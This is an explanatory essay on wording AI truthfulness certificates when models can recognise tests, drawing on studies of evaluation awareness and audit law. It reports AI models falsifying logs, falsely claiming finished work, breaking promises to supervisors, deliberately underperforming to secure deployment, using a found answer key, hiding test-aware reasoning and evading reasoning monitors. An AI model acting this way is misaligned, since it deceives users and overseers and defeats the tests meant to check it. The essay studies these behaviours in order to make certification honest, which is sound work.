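# How to word AI truthfulness certificates when models may recognise tests

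## What does a truthfulness certificate claim, and why does test recognition matter to it?

A truthfulness certificate is a published statement by a named issuer that a particular version of an AI system meets a stated standard of truthfulness or honesty in a stated setting. It is for people who cannot easily check the system themselves, such as a customer deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer. The idea comes from product certification. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a policy document from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, defines certification as a statement by an independent body that a system has met pre-established criteria.

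Most evidence about whether an AI system is honest comes from staged tests, which are interactions that evaluators build or select to measure behaviour. Staged tests work well for a lift cable because it cannot notice them, but a language model often can. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not it says so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time and disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A model with test-conditional honesty, meaning that it is honest when it takes an interaction to be a test and less honest when it does not, can earn an excellent certificate and then mislead the people who rely on it.

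### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means not stating falsehoods, whether or not the system represents them as false. Honesty means not stating what the system represents as false, and not misleading by other means. The two usually go together, but a system can have either one without the other.

Suppose an insurer's AI assistant answers customers' questions about their policies. The insurer stops covering physiotherapy, but nobody updates the documents the assistant uses. A customer then asks whether her policy covers physiotherapy. If the assistant says yes, its answer is false but honest, because it matches those documents. If it says no because it has learned to discourage claims that its documents show to be valid, its answer is dishonest even though it is true. An evaluator who checks both answers against the current policy will fail the honest one and pass the dishonest one.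 To catch the dishonest answer, she needs evidence of what the assistant took to be true, which is hard to get.

### The 2021 proposal

That difficulty is one reason why *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) bases its proposal on truthfulness. It uses "honest" more narrowly than the definition above, for a system that asserts only what it believes. It points out that a developer who wanted to escape an honesty standard could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Also, if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood, and it will then pass the honesty check while misleading people. *Truthful AI* still recommends that evaluators test for honesty as a supplement, because if a system's statements always match its apparent beliefs, its occasional falsehoods are less likely to be ones that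 training has shaped to do harm.

No system avoids every falsehood, so the proposed standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators first decide whether the statement is likely to be false, using everything known about the matter, including anything learned afterwards. They then decide whether AI systems of the day could have recognised this, for instance by putting other systems with a similar purpose in the same situation and comparing the answers. They use AI systems generally as the benchmark because judging each system by its own abilities would reward a company for deploying a weak one.

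Under this proposal, ignorance excuses a false statement only if nobody should have supplied the missing information. In the physiotherapy case, the insurer had the new terms and should have loaded them, so the assistant's honest "yes" would count against the insurer in much the same way as if the assistant had known it was false.

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to judge truthfulness. A certification body examines a system before deployment and certifies it if it meets the standard. After deployment, an adjudication body rules on particular statements that people report. Certification requires extensive access to the system and some guarantee that the developer will deploy that same system. Adjudication requires records of what the system said and in what context, but it deals with real conversations. The arrangement could be voluntary. Developers would seek a certificate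 because customers wanted one, and the certifier could revoke it if the system performed badly in use.

Critics of the proposal object that no such body can certify truth, only that its assessors found a system's statements acceptable, which is better described as credibility. This matters once developers train their systems to pass, because training then pushes systems towards whatever the assessors accept, and away from the truth where the assessors are wrong. If nearly everyone, including the assessors, believes something false, a system that repeats it will pass, while one that denies it may fail. Even if explicit falsehoods are banned, a system can still mislead customers by selecting facts in a slanted way or by making a true remark from which they will predictably draw the wrong conclusion. A system with an incentive to mislead may use these methods more, on customers whom the certificate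 has made more trusting.

Evans and colleagues concede part of this. They say their standard strictly concerns "suspected" falsehoods, since evaluators can only use their best judgement. They would let systems dissent from the consensus if the systems express suitable uncertainty, and would keep many rulings provisional. They also want users to be able to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the last answer misleading. These are sensible protections against error, but the assessors still make the final judgement.

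How much the objection matters depends on the subject. The gap between credible and true could be wide for the employment effects of a minimum wage, where informed people disagree. It is usually narrow for insurance policies, because assessors can check most answers against the contract. Even there, a certificate should name who judged the answers and which documents they used, because readers otherwise cannot tell how close "acceptable to the assessors" comes to "true".

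### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has five parts: issuer, scope, claim, evidence and expiry. Here is how they might look for the insurance assistant, which we assume from here on answers 100,000 customer questions a month.

| Part | What it settles | The insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who vouches for the statement | An independent testing body, under contract to the insurer |
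| Scope | Model version, product, users, tasks and period | Version 3 of the assistant, in the insurer's web chat, answering customers' questions about cover and claims during the next twelve months |
| Claim | Which behaviour, at what rate | Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest |
| Evidence | What the issuer did and found | 3,000 staged questions, no dishonest answer |
| Expiry | When the statement lapses | After twelve months, or at any change of model version |

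The scope of a certificate is hard to define. A customer using a web chat has no general technical way to confirm that the software is the version the issuer examined. Evans and colleagues suggest occasional audits instead, with loss of the certificate as the penalty for switching versions. Specifying the version number is also not enough, because a change in the assistant's documents or instructions can alter its answers while the model stays the same. The physiotherapy error, for example, came from an outdated document.

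The claim needs a unit, such as answers or conversations. If customers ask five questions per conversation, one dishonest answer in 1,000 could mean one affected conversation in 200. Evans and colleagues add that a rate per statement is easy to game, because a system can dilute its falsehoods with many obviously true statements. They would also have evaluators consider how bad the worst falsehoods are, as well as how often falsehoods occur on average.

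Certificates expire because products change, and also because the negligence standard compares a system with others available at the same time. As AI improves, an error that was excusable one year may count as negligent the next.

In the example, the evidence is a record of 3,000 staged questions that drew no dishonest answer. The claim that "fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest" is an inference from that record to conversations with customers, most of which have not happened yet.

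### Audit and certification duties in late 2026

Laws on independent AI audits are recent and mostly concern matters other than truthfulness. Illinois went furthest in the United States with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the Act and to assess their internal controls. They must also publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

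The Act covers catastrophic risk and does not require its auditors to grade a chatbot's answers. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it bans material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's safety framework from 1 January 2027. That ban applies to what the company says about its models, but not to what the models say.

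CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry coalition, opposed the audit requirement, complaining that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications. Anyone who audits truthfulness should expect the same complaint, because the verdict depends heavily on what the assessor counts as a falsehood.

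Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditing that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out covered AI audits from 1 January 2029. The registry is due to open during 2027. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and they must describe the audit's limitations in each report. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-recognised verification organisations. Neither law requires a company to get an audit, but under SB 813 a court may consider one in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

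Several other duties apply more directly to the products people talk to. California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion-chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state's AB 1609 covers customer-service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, so it may well apply to a large insurer's assistant. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) lists duties to disclose that the customer is talking to a chatbot and to provide access to a human agent, but no duty of accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems, according to Cooley. Accounts of New York's law conflict. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mentions a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough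 to qualify, while Cooley finds no audit duty in the law.

None of these regimes, as the lawyers and reporters describe them, requires anyone to certify truthfulness as such. The insurance assistant's certificate would therefore be voluntary, and its issuer would have to choose and defend the standard. California's rule that an audit report must describe its limitations is worth copying, because a certificate based on staged tests has a large limitation.

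### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the testing body asks the assistant 3,000 staged questions and finds no dishonest answers. It cannot conclude that the assistant is never dishonest, because the test may have missed a rare fault. It can, however, calculate an upper confidence bound on the rate of dishonest answers. This is a ceiling computed from the sample by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate in, say, 95% of samples.

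For a run with no failures the calculation is short. Let p be the true rate of dishonest answers and n the number of questions. Each answer is clean with probability 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, all n answers are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, which is the certificate's "1 in 1,000".

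The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular assistant's rate is below 0.1%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass all 3,000 questions about one time in 20, and one with a rate of 0.2% about one time in 400. Calculating the probability for a particular assistant would also require an estimate of how common dishonest assistants are to begin with.

Lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of clean tests needed from 300 to 30,000. A single dishonest answer among the 3,000 would raise the ceiling from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Evans and colleagues similarly concluded that measuring a rate of one in 1,000 takes at least thousands of inputs, so evaluators need to automate part of the work. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 questions are 100 questions, each in thirty wordings, the effective number of trials may be closer to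 100, for which the rule gives a ceiling of 3%. The graders must also catch every dishonest answer, or the count of zero is weaker evidence than it appears.

Even if the testing body gets all of this right, p is the rate of dishonest answers on staged questions, which may differ from the rate in real use, r. A bound on p supports a bound on r only if there is some further reason to think that the two are equal or close. An assistant that recognises every staged question and answers it honestly would pass all 3,000 tests, whatever the value of r. A reader of the certificate would expect at most about 100 dishonest answers among the month's 100,000, but if r were 5%, there would be about 5,000. Raising the number of tests to 30,000 would lower the bound on p to 0.01% but provide no information about r.

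Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that if automated testers behave differently from human users, a system might be truthful during certification and lie to real people afterwards. They proposed making the test inputs highly representative of deployment and supplementing certification with checks of real conversations. Representative inputs solve the ordinary problem of a test with the wrong mix of questions. If the testing body asks too many questions about claims and too few about cover, it can reweight the results, because the rate for each type of question is still correct. Reweighting does not help if the model recognises tests. It may answer an identically worded question differently when the context suggests an evaluation than when it suggests a customer, so the rate for each type of question may itself be wrong.

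Test recognition affects some failures much less than others. The stale physiotherapy document leads the assistant to give the same false "yes" in a test as it does with a customer, because the assistant's ignorance does not depend on who is asking. Staged tests can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about honest mistakes, as long as the questions are representative and the model tries equally hard in both settings. Dishonesty involves choosing what to say, and that choice can depend on the audience, so a clean test record is weaker evidence for honesty than for accuracy. O'Brien reports that some models have already adjusted their answers strategically when they recognised a test.

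## Do models behave differently when they think they are being tested?

Many do, but they may behave better or worse. Experiments on honesty show that a model can become much more honest when it believes its grader rewards honesty, in which case a clean test record overstates its honesty. But when two OpenAI researchers compared a safety test with real use in November 2026, all six models behaved worse in the test. That study measured whether AI agents respect warnings, not whether they are honest.

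### Honesty and reasoning about tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes shows that a model has recognised a test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 occasionally wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment", where alignment means behaving as its developers intend. If o3 behaves better after such a remark, the remark may not be the cause, since the tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the easiest to pass. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, therefore altered the reasoning directly in a study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals. Covert behaviour rose when they suppressed reasoning about the test and fell when they added it. OpenAI accordingly said in a March 2026 post that this awareness causally influences misaligned behaviour.

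Much of the covert behaviour in the study's scenarios is dishonesty. In Log Falsification, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) has recorded values above a required threshold and can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. In Impossible Coding Task, it can falsely claim to have finished work that nobody could finish. These scenarios put a model under unusual pressure, so they are a poor guide to how often it would lie to a customer. The intervention supports the narrower conclusion that thinking about a test can make a model more honest than it would otherwise be in the same situation.

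OpenAI's post also describes metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone grades or oversees a task when the task does not mention this. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. The habit grew during o3's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns to produce outputs that a grader scores highly. Over one stretch of this training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it recognised the test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also became more common in tests of engineering skill.

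Thinking more about grading did not reliably make o3 more honest. In one scenario, o3 filled in a private survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if its answers looked too power-seeking. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In another scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a quiz would stop its deployment. Between the end of that training and o3's release, metagaming in this scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and the rate of misaligned actions, in this case deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model also changed in other ways over this period, so these figures do not show that metagaming caused the underperformance. They are, however, evidence against a general rule that models behave well when they think about their grader.

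### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A model's honesty in a test may depend on its guess about what the grader wants, and that guess may be wrong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader's preference. They trained each copy on synthetic documents, such as mock news articles and academic papers, written as though a particular claim were true. They did not state the preference in the prompt, because a capable model may treat such a statement as a trap and do whatever it thinks the evaluator hopes to see.

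One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that everyone else wants the same thing, and might then follow the grader's preference to please its developer.

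The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it cannot complete the task without that tool. They ran the task about 300 times in each condition, on an early and a late checkpoint of o3 (copies of the model saved partway through training). The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
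|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With 300 runs, the sampling error on each of the late checkpoint's rates is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain a gap of 78 points. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded and went against what it believed the leadership wanted. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning.

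The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion left that rate roughly unchanged, while believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered it to 9%. The gap between 87% and 9% therefore reflects a fall in lying, not a rise. This is more worrying for a certificate than a rise would be, because a model that usually breaks its word can look fairly trustworthy in a test it believes rewards honesty.

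Some of the fall may have come from the documents' focus on honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets pushed the rate well below its starting level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. Since both copies read about honesty, the gap between them is better evidence than the fall from the starting level. Højmark and colleagues add in the accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that the effect also appeared in Log Falsification, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the promise scenario.

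The researchers also tested their method on preferences they had planted. They trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They still could not rule out every accidental difference between the sets of documents.

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training and were never products, and the task forced them to choose between honesty and success, so the 78-point gap is not an estimate for an insurer's chatbot. The trend across checkpoints may still carry over. In 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones did. Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. If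 the insurance assistant had this tendency, its answers to the 3,000 staged questions would partly reflect its prediction of which answers the testing body wanted.

### Respect for warnings in tests and in real use

All of these experiments compare one artificial condition with another. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, instead compared a test with real use. They studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. According to Infobae, a news site that reported the study's figures, the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

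All six models succeeded less often in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their output identified the task as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The lower success rates are the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved best when they noticed a test.

Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. When a model's reasoning identified the true objective, respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. When its reasoning identified the objective as resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The confusion is understandable because a warning inside a file can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, which an agent should ignore.

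These percentages alone do not establish cause and effect, because a model already inclined to respect the warning might also be more likely to describe the test as one about warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model's belief about the objective can therefore change its conduct, but may not explain the whole gap between the test and real use. The researchers matched test cases to real cases only approximately, and evaluators tend to choose difficult situations, so some of the gap may exist because the test was harder. The models that misread the test most often had the largest gaps, but six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

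A developer could still reasonably use such a test to choose between two models. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in production. But a ranking is not enough to support the insurer's certificate, which states a rate of "fewer than 1 answer in 1,000", because the test gave the wrong rate for every model in the study.

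In up to 23.5% of Hsu and Arnesen's real cases, the model wrongly suspected a test. The rate in ordinary traffic seems far lower. In its March post, OpenAI reported that reviewers had confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The two sets of figures come from different models and count different things. Hsu and Arnesen looked at moments when an agent met a warning or obstacle, which are the moments that most resemble a test. An insurance customer who asks an awkward question about a refused claim may also look like an evaluator to the assistant. Suspicion of a test can therefore affect some real conversations, possibly including those where honesty matters most.

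An agent can ignore a warning and then truthfully report that it did, so Hsu and Arnesen's result about warnings does not show that models are more honest with customers than with testers. It does suggest how they could be, because a model could misread an honesty test as easily as a test about warnings. If the assistant mistook a staged question about a refused claim for a check on its loyalty to the insurer, it might conceal cover that it would have disclosed to a real customer.

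### Telling a model that it is in a test

Experimenters can also tell a model outright that it is in a test. A November 2026 post describes trying this on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test that offers a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without any label, and 7% of the time when an added line said that the environment was a benchmark. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The author calls the finding tentative, and it concerns cheating on tasks rather than honesty in answers.

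If the finding holds, an issuer cannot measure the effect of test recognition on one version of a model and assume the next version will show the same effect. The label also distorts the comparison between versions. The newer model cheated 23 points less than the older one without the label and 46 points less with it, so a developer who used only an obvious benchmark would have seen twice the improvement.

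Other training can reverse the effect, so that a model behaves worse when it believes it is being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 by Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Many such environments contain malformed or impossible tasks, which mainly teach a model to cheat. The resulting model cheated on benchmarks but still refused to escape onto the internet or help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Because the researchers set out to produce a bad model, their result does not indicate how common the problem is among released models.

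Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from a bare statement, which is compatible with both of these results. The models' output already identified the situation as a test in more than half of the test cases, so the statement may have added little new information. A label can also hint at the objective. The word "benchmark" may suggest that cheating would spoil a measurement, while a visible grader may suggest that only the score counts. Adding or removing a label may therefore change what the model infers about the objective as well as whether it recognises a test.

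### Recognition that models do not voice

A model's written reasoning reveals only some of the times it recognises a test. Suppose the insurance assistant matched Claude Opus 4.6, recognising 80% of tests and disclosing this in 2.3% of all tests. Of the 3,000 staged questions, it would recognise 2,400 as tests and disclose this in 69. If the testing body threw out those 69 and certified the assistant on the rest, the assistant would still have recognised 2,331 of the remaining 2,931 questions as tests, or about 80%.

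Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so in its activations, the internal numerical states from which it produces text. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025. During training, the model's representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger, and they became active when it read staged emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

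Even with internal representations linked to test recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test recognition explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic said it still could not rule out that recognition partly accounted for the model's low deception rates in tests. The company doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone and suggested that recognising a test might simply make its ethical principles more salient. Whatever the reason, a certificate based on those rates would then make the model look more honest than it is in ordinary use. Suppressing a representation of "suspicious content" might also make a model less wary in general, which could account for some of the extra misbehaviour seen under suppression.

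Later models show similar signs during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not voice any awareness. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5's unvoiced reasoning about graders increased over training. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which suggests that the representation was affecting its behaviour. These measurements come from training, so they do not show how often this happens in tests or conversations with customers.

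A drop in how often a model says it recognises a test is therefore hard to interpret. In Log Falsification, o3's rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of its capabilities training to 2.7% in the released version, and its rate of misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. This could mean that safety training worked, but OpenAI acknowledges that o3 may instead have learned not to write its metagaming down. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.

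The developers' more recent documents are no more reassuring. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model might deliberately underperform in a test, for instance to improve its chances of deployment. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to the same document, the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is a failure of honesty. The tests alone cannot show whether the newer model is also less honest with its users.

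### What a certificate may assume

The evidence gives more reason to worry that tests overstate a model's honesty than that they understate it. The anti-scheming experiments, the work on beliefs about graders and Anthropic's study of Sonnet 4.5 all found that a model can behave better because it is thinking about a test or a grader. But the work on graders also shows that the effect depends on what the model thinks the grader rewards, which an issuer usually cannot know for sure.

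The same assistant can seem more or less honest in a test than it is with customers, depending on what the questions appear to be checking. Suppose the insurance assistant is dishonest in 1% of its answers to customers. In staged questions, it is dishonest in 0.1% of answers when it thinks the testers are checking its honesty, and in 3% when it thinks they are checking whether it saves the insurer money. If it makes the first guess for 90% of the questions and the second for the rest, its test rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%, which is lower than its rate with customers. If it makes each guess half the time, its test rate is 1.55%, which is higher.

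The difference between the two rates, known as the evaluation differential, can therefore be positive or negative, and the issuer should not assume either sign without evidence about the particular system. If the assistant passes all 3,000 staged questions, the issuer may not write that customers can expect the same or better, or that the assistant must be less honest with customers because it probably behaved better for the test. If the assistant instead gives 30 dishonest answers, a rate of 1%, the insurer may cite Hsu and Arnesen to argue that the assistant misunderstood the test and does better in real use. That might be true, but their study did not measure honesty or test this assistant, so the issuer should not reduce the figure because of it.

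The issuer can truthfully report what the assistant did with the staged questions and add that its answers to customers may be more or less honest. Because the assistant's behaviour depends so much on its guess about the objective, the issuer should also disclose what the test instructions revealed about grading and, where the assistant's reasoning is available, how often it named an objective and which one. If the testers found no mention of a test in that reasoning, the issuer should report only that, because a search of written reasoning cannot support the much stronger claim that the assistant did not recognise the tests.

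## What can a good test score support by itself?

A good test score supports claims about how a system behaved in the tests, and sometimes about what it can do. To support a claim about how the system behaves with customers, the issuer needs a further premise that links the two settings. Several papers from 2026 prove versions of this. Their proofs are short and easy to overstate. They concern what an issuer can infer without such a premise, and they do not show that real models deceive their testers.

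### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, compare how a model handles the same task in two kinds of context. The context is everything around the task, such as the system prompt, the available tools and the formatting. One set of contexts resembles a test and the other resembles ordinary use. If P_T is the average rate of a behaviour in the first set and P_D is the average rate in the second, the evaluation differential is

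ED = P_T − P_D

For dishonesty, a negative differential means that the assistant is dishonest more often with customers than in tests. Each behaviour has its own differential, so an assistant could have none for accuracy and a large one for honesty. A differential can exist even if the assistant doesn't recognise tests. For example, an assistant might be more honest when questions are written in full sentences. If testers write in full sentences more often than customers do, the differential for dishonesty will be negative.

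An auditor can get the differential wrong in two ways. If graders judge test answers more leniently than customers' answers, the difference in grading will look like a difference in behaviour. The contexts chosen to represent ordinary use may also be unrepresentative. An insurer that chose only questions about renewal dates would probably find little dishonesty in either setting, and therefore almost no differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent parties to be able to contest the choice of contexts, and they advise auditors to try several selections where use is varied.

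They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose two models each face test-like contexts half the time and ordinary ones the other half. The first scores 1 in every test-like context and 0 in every ordinary one. The second scores 1/2 everywhere. Both average 1/2, but the first has a differential of 1 and the second 0. Running the benchmark more often does not help if the evaluator still reports only the average.

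Suppose the testing body disguises half of its 3,000 staged questions as customer chats, finds 30 dishonest answers and reports a rate of 1%. One assistant could have given 15 dishonest answers in each half. Another could have given none to the obvious tests and all 30 to the disguised ones, a rate of 2% in that half. The testing body could tell these assistants apart by reporting the two halves separately. The proof is a good argument against publishing one average, but not against testing in both contexts.

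The proof is also weaker when the average is close to zero. Rates cannot be negative, so if two equal halves average 0.1%, neither half can exceed 0.2%. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that no average score can rule out very different behaviour in the two contexts. They are right about the usual benchmark, though, because all of its questions are test-like and its average includes no ordinary use.

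### Which claims survive a differential

In one of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in deployment. Suppose other evidence, such as experiments that suppress test recognition, suggests a differential (ED) of −20 percentage points. The deployment rate, P_D, would then be P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%, so the claim would be false even though the test rate was half the claimed limit. In general, a claim that P_D is at most τ is false when ED is less than P_T − τ, which in this example is −5 points.

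The insurance assistant has much less room to be more dishonest with customers than in tests. Its ceiling is 0.1%, and 3,000 clean answers only bound the test rate at 0.1%, so the claim about customers follows only if their rate is no higher. With 30,000 clean answers, the bound would be 0.01%, and the claim would hold even if the rate with customers were up to 0.09 percentage points higher than in tests. That margin is tiny compared with the changes of tens of points in the experiments on beliefs about graders, though those experiments used artificial pressure.

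Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into four classes according to how a differential between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use affects them. The safest class includes claims that something can happen. If the assistant gives one dishonest answer in a test, the issuer can write that it is capable of dishonesty under those conditions, however it behaves with customers. This class also includes bounds that match the direction of the differential. The issuer can write that "the assistant is dishonest with customers no more often than in our tests" if it has evidence that the tests provoke more dishonesty than ordinary use does. Tempting questions do not guarantee this, because an assistant may become more careful when a question looks like a trap.

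A good score gives weaker support to claims about how often something happens. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 staged answers are dishonest. If the differential is substantial, the issuer can't use this result to estimate that "0.5% of the assistant's answers are dishonest" when customers use it. If the issuer knows the direction of the differential, it can give a bound instead, such as "at most about 0.5%", with an allowance for sampling error. Otherwise it should write that "0.5% of answers to our staged questions were dishonest".

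The certificate's own claim, "fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest", belongs to a third class, claims that a rate stays below a threshold. These can fail outright, as in the scheming example, and the issuer must then restrict the claim to the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider claims about deception the most vulnerable, because a model that recognises an evaluation has more incentive to suppress deception than any other behaviour.

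Nobody can estimate the differential for claims in the fourth class. Sometimes the obstacle is practical, such as the testing body having no access to customer chats. In other cases, the task has no counterpart in real use. Suppose a staged scenario shows the assistant a forged memo in which the insurer's chief executive promises it an upgrade for denying valid claims. No customer conversation resembles this, so there is no real-use rate to compare with the test rate. The issuer can describe what happened in the scenario but should not infer a rate for customers from it.

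For now, the insurance assistant's claim also belongs in this fourth class, because nobody has measured its differential. The evidence supports only a statement that is weak for a certificate: "we found no dishonest answer to 3,000 staged questions, and we have not established whether the assistant is as honest with customers".

Published evaluations often support similarly limited claims. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was answering BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the score as a record of what the model did under those conditions, but not as a measure of how well it would research a user's question. In another case, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, compared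 with under 1% of real conversations. Since Anthropic did not report how the model's behaviour differed, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the coding score as undetermined for real work. They also suspend any deployment claim based on the test for destructive actions.

These verdicts come from public reports, and Vishwarupe and colleagues had not yet tried their audit procedure, TRACE, on a live evaluation. The arithmetic is sound, but an auditor needs a credible estimate of the differential, and none of these cases supplied one for deployment.

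### When a clean record is strong evidence

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test record can be strong evidence, and that evaluators can calculate when it is. Inferring deployment behaviour from tests requires enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and a result that reflects a real property of the system rather than skill at passing tests. The rule of three shows how many trials are enough to set an upper limit on a failure rate.

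Kaur measures the strength of a result by comparing how likely it is under two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, because most systems with either rate would pass.

By the same calculation, the assistant is about 4.5 times as likely to answer all 3,000 questions honestly if its rate of dishonest answers is 0.05% as it is if the rate is 0.1%. Even one dishonest answer would favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 2.2, because an assistant with a rate of 0.1% would give three on average. A single failure therefore does not always outweigh a long run of successes.

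These calculations treat the rate as a property of the model, but Kaur points out that it also depends on how the evaluators test. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial draws bad behaviour from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it draws bad behaviour from a safe one. The evidence in n clean trials, measured in bits, is

n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

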